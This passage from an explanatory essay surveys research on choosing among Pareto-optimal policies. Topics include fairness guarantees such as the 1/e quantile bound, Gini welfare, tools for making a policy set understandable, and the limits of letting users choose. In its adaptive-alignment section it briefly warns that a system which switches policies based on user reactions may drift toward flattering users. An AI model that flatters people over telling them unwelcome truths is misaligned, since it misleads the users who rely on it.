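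The main theorem is that some policy has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everybody, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the policy at the shape's centre of gravity. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs, so the policies that a person likes no better than the central one lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. Grünbaum's inequality, a result in geometry, guarantees that such a cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

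No higher guarantee is possible in general. For example, if ten people each want a different one of ten actions, the highest achievable minimum rank is about 39%. The central policy does not depend on anyone's preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues search for the highest minimum rank possible in each case.

The argument also works with a limit on average cost, because the limit is another linear constraint. Removing the unsafe policies leaves a smaller convex set, so there is at least one safe policy that everyone ranks at or above the 37th percentile of safe policies.

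Other rules are harder to compute. If people approve only policies above a threshold greater than 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard, so no efficient method handles every case unless P = NP. Alamdari and colleagues used standard optimisation software and estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies.

Their experiments simulated an inspector who could check one of five warehouses at a time, and people who cared about different warehouses. In the table, the Gini index measures inequality, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's rewards, scaled to between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

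| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The ranking-based rules did much better on equality, and choosing the policy with the largest sum of rewards gave almost no weight to one person. However, the simulation drew the size of each person's penalties at random, which distorts the results of rules that use raw scores. Rules that add or compare rescaled rewards would have been a harder test for the rankings.

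For language models, the ranks may be uninformative because most of the volume would consist of policies that produce gibberish, so A, C and D would all rank near 100% for everybody. Ranking only the shortlist avoids this but loses information. Two reward models rank the members of their Pareto set in opposite orders, apart from ties, so a Borda count with two equal groups gives every member the same total.

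Some rules also take group size into account. If 70% of users share model 1's preferences, both the Borda count on the shortlist and a sum weighted by group size select A. The highest-minimum rule selects C whether the smaller group has 30% of the users or 1%. Voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

### Fairness within a set of policies

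A developer can also build fairness into the set. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) trains policies on the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts a policy's scores from lowest to highest and gives lower scores more weight. If the lowest score has weight w, A and D each get 2w + 9(1 − w) and C gets 5. C wins when w is above 4/7. Below 4/7, A and D tie for first.

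Siddique and colleagues prove that the policies reachable by weighted sums always include one that is best by this measure. The result relies on random mixing, because choosing A or D with equal probability beats C. Without mixing, C can be the best policy, but no weighted sum selects it.

A fair policy may need to remember what it has done. Suppose an agent has already earned 10 points for person 1 and none for person 2, and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher, (5, 5) is worth 5 on its own and (0, 10) is worth only 2. But adding (5, 5) would bring the totals to (15, 5), worth 7, while adding (0, 10) would bring them to (10, 10), worth 10, so (0, 10) is the fairer choice. A chatbot that switches between policies A and D could use the same idea to stop one person from repeatedly getting the policy meant for someone else.

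In three simulated tasks, including one where the agent must protect both sea otters and the endangered abalone they eat, these methods scored higher on Gini welfare than the alternatives, as expected since they were trained on it. A more useful result is that the version with memory and random choice covered the Pareto front at least as well as the other methods. However, Gini weights apply to rewards by rank, starting with the lowest, so people can use them to set how much the worst-off reward matters but not to favour a particular reward.

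### Making a set intelligible

People who choose a policy themselves need more than a list of scores. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for exploring a set of solutions, including visualising the set, looking for patterns in it and showing how uncertain the scores are. It finds that these methods are scattered across fields.

Policies with similar scores can also behave differently in ways that people care about. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, give the example of a submarine that has to balance collecting treasure against saving time. Two policies with nearly the same scores may send it in opposite directions, one of them into riskier waters. Their tool records 50 runs of each policy, uses a neural network to summarise each run, and flags pairs of policies that have close scores but very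 different behaviour. It doesn't assess whether a difference matters, so a person has to review the flagged pairs. For a chatbot, such a pair might be a policy that refuses risky requests and one that answers them vaguely.

Weights are easier to understand when a developer restates them as thresholds, the worst results someone is prepared to accept. Yang, Liu and colleagues derive formulas for this conversion in *Learning the Optimal Policy for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, for a setting where each person either receives a treatment or doesn't.

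A simpler version works for any finished policy. If a policy maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, it also maximises reward 1 among policies that do at least as well on the other rewards, because any policy that beat it on reward 1 and matched it on the others would have a higher sum. So instead of saying "70% weight on model 1", a developer can describe A as "the policy that scores highest on model 1 among those scoring at least 2 on model 2". Many people would reject that choice as soon as they read the description. C can be described the same way, with a minimum of 5, although no weighting selects it.

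### Testing a shortlist, and adjusting later

The blind comparisons of policies' answers described earlier are also a good way to choose from a shortlist, because they need no zero point or unit. But the winner can depend on whether people are asked to name their favourite policy or to compare two at a time. Suppose A is the favourite of 40% of people, D of 35% and C of 25%, and everyone whose favourite is A or D puts C second. A wins on first choices, but C wins both of its head-to-head comparisons, beating A by 60% to 40% and D by 65% to 35%.

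Small tests can also mislead. If 55 of 100 people prefer C to A, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so A could well be the more popular policy. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 points. If the developer can offer more than one policy, the 40% and 35% are a reason to offer A and D as well.

Users can also change the policy after release. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose a system that switches policy when the user's reactions suggest displeasure, as the apologising agent described earlier does. It starts each user on a default policy, and could then jump straight to a better match or move along the front in small steps, which users may find less jarring. They report no experiments. Any policy the system might switch to would also need to pass the safety test beforehand.

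Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the system can correct itself only after it has behaved in a way the user dislikes, so it may also need to explain its behaviour and make amends. The user also no longer knowingly chooses a policy, and their reactions may favour one that flatters them over one that tells them something unwelcome. A visible setting avoids that problem but takes more effort to use.

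### Does a menu just move the value judgement?

A critic can say that returning a set of policies solves nothing, because someone still has to decide how much each reward model counts. Returning a set only moves that decision from the developer to a user, a manager or a voting rule. Peschl makes a related point about alignment in general, that better ways to specify goals don't settle which values to encode.

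The critic is right that someone still has to make the judgement. The usual reply, which has some merit, is that producing a set of policies makes that judgement visible. If a company trains only policy A, it can publish its weights, but nobody outside would learn that policy C was available or what trade-offs it would have involved. A regulator or user who can see the whole set can ask why the company chose A.

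A company can compute the set of safe policies, choose one privately and release only that one, leaving outsiders no better informed than before. Even a public menu of policies reflects earlier decisions about which reward models to train, where to set the cost limit and which policies to leave off. Many users will never change the default, so the developer in effect chooses for them. Publishing the rejected policies' scores and sample answers, along with the reason for the default, would improve accountability more than adding options.

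Letting users choose the policy is also more reasonable when they bear the consequences themselves, as when a user picks short answers over long ones. But a landlord who uses a chatbot to write to tenants might pick the most forceful policy available, and the tenants would have to live with the result without having any say in the choice.

None of the selection rules helps the tenants by itself. Voting and fairness rules protect only those whose preferences appear in a reward model. Under Alamdari and colleagues' veto rule, a person without a reward function has no veto, and in MORAL only the person answering the questions can change the balance between objectives. The otters and abalone are better represented because the researchers gave each species its own objective, even though they couldn't ask the animals for their preferences.

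Developers could protect people who are affected by a system but don't use it by training a reward model on those people's judgements and requiring policies to reach a minimum score on it. Users with other priorities couldn't trade this minimum away, as they could if the score were only weighted against other objectives. Until such a model exists, the safety limit may be the only protection these people have, which is a good reason not to let users adjust it.
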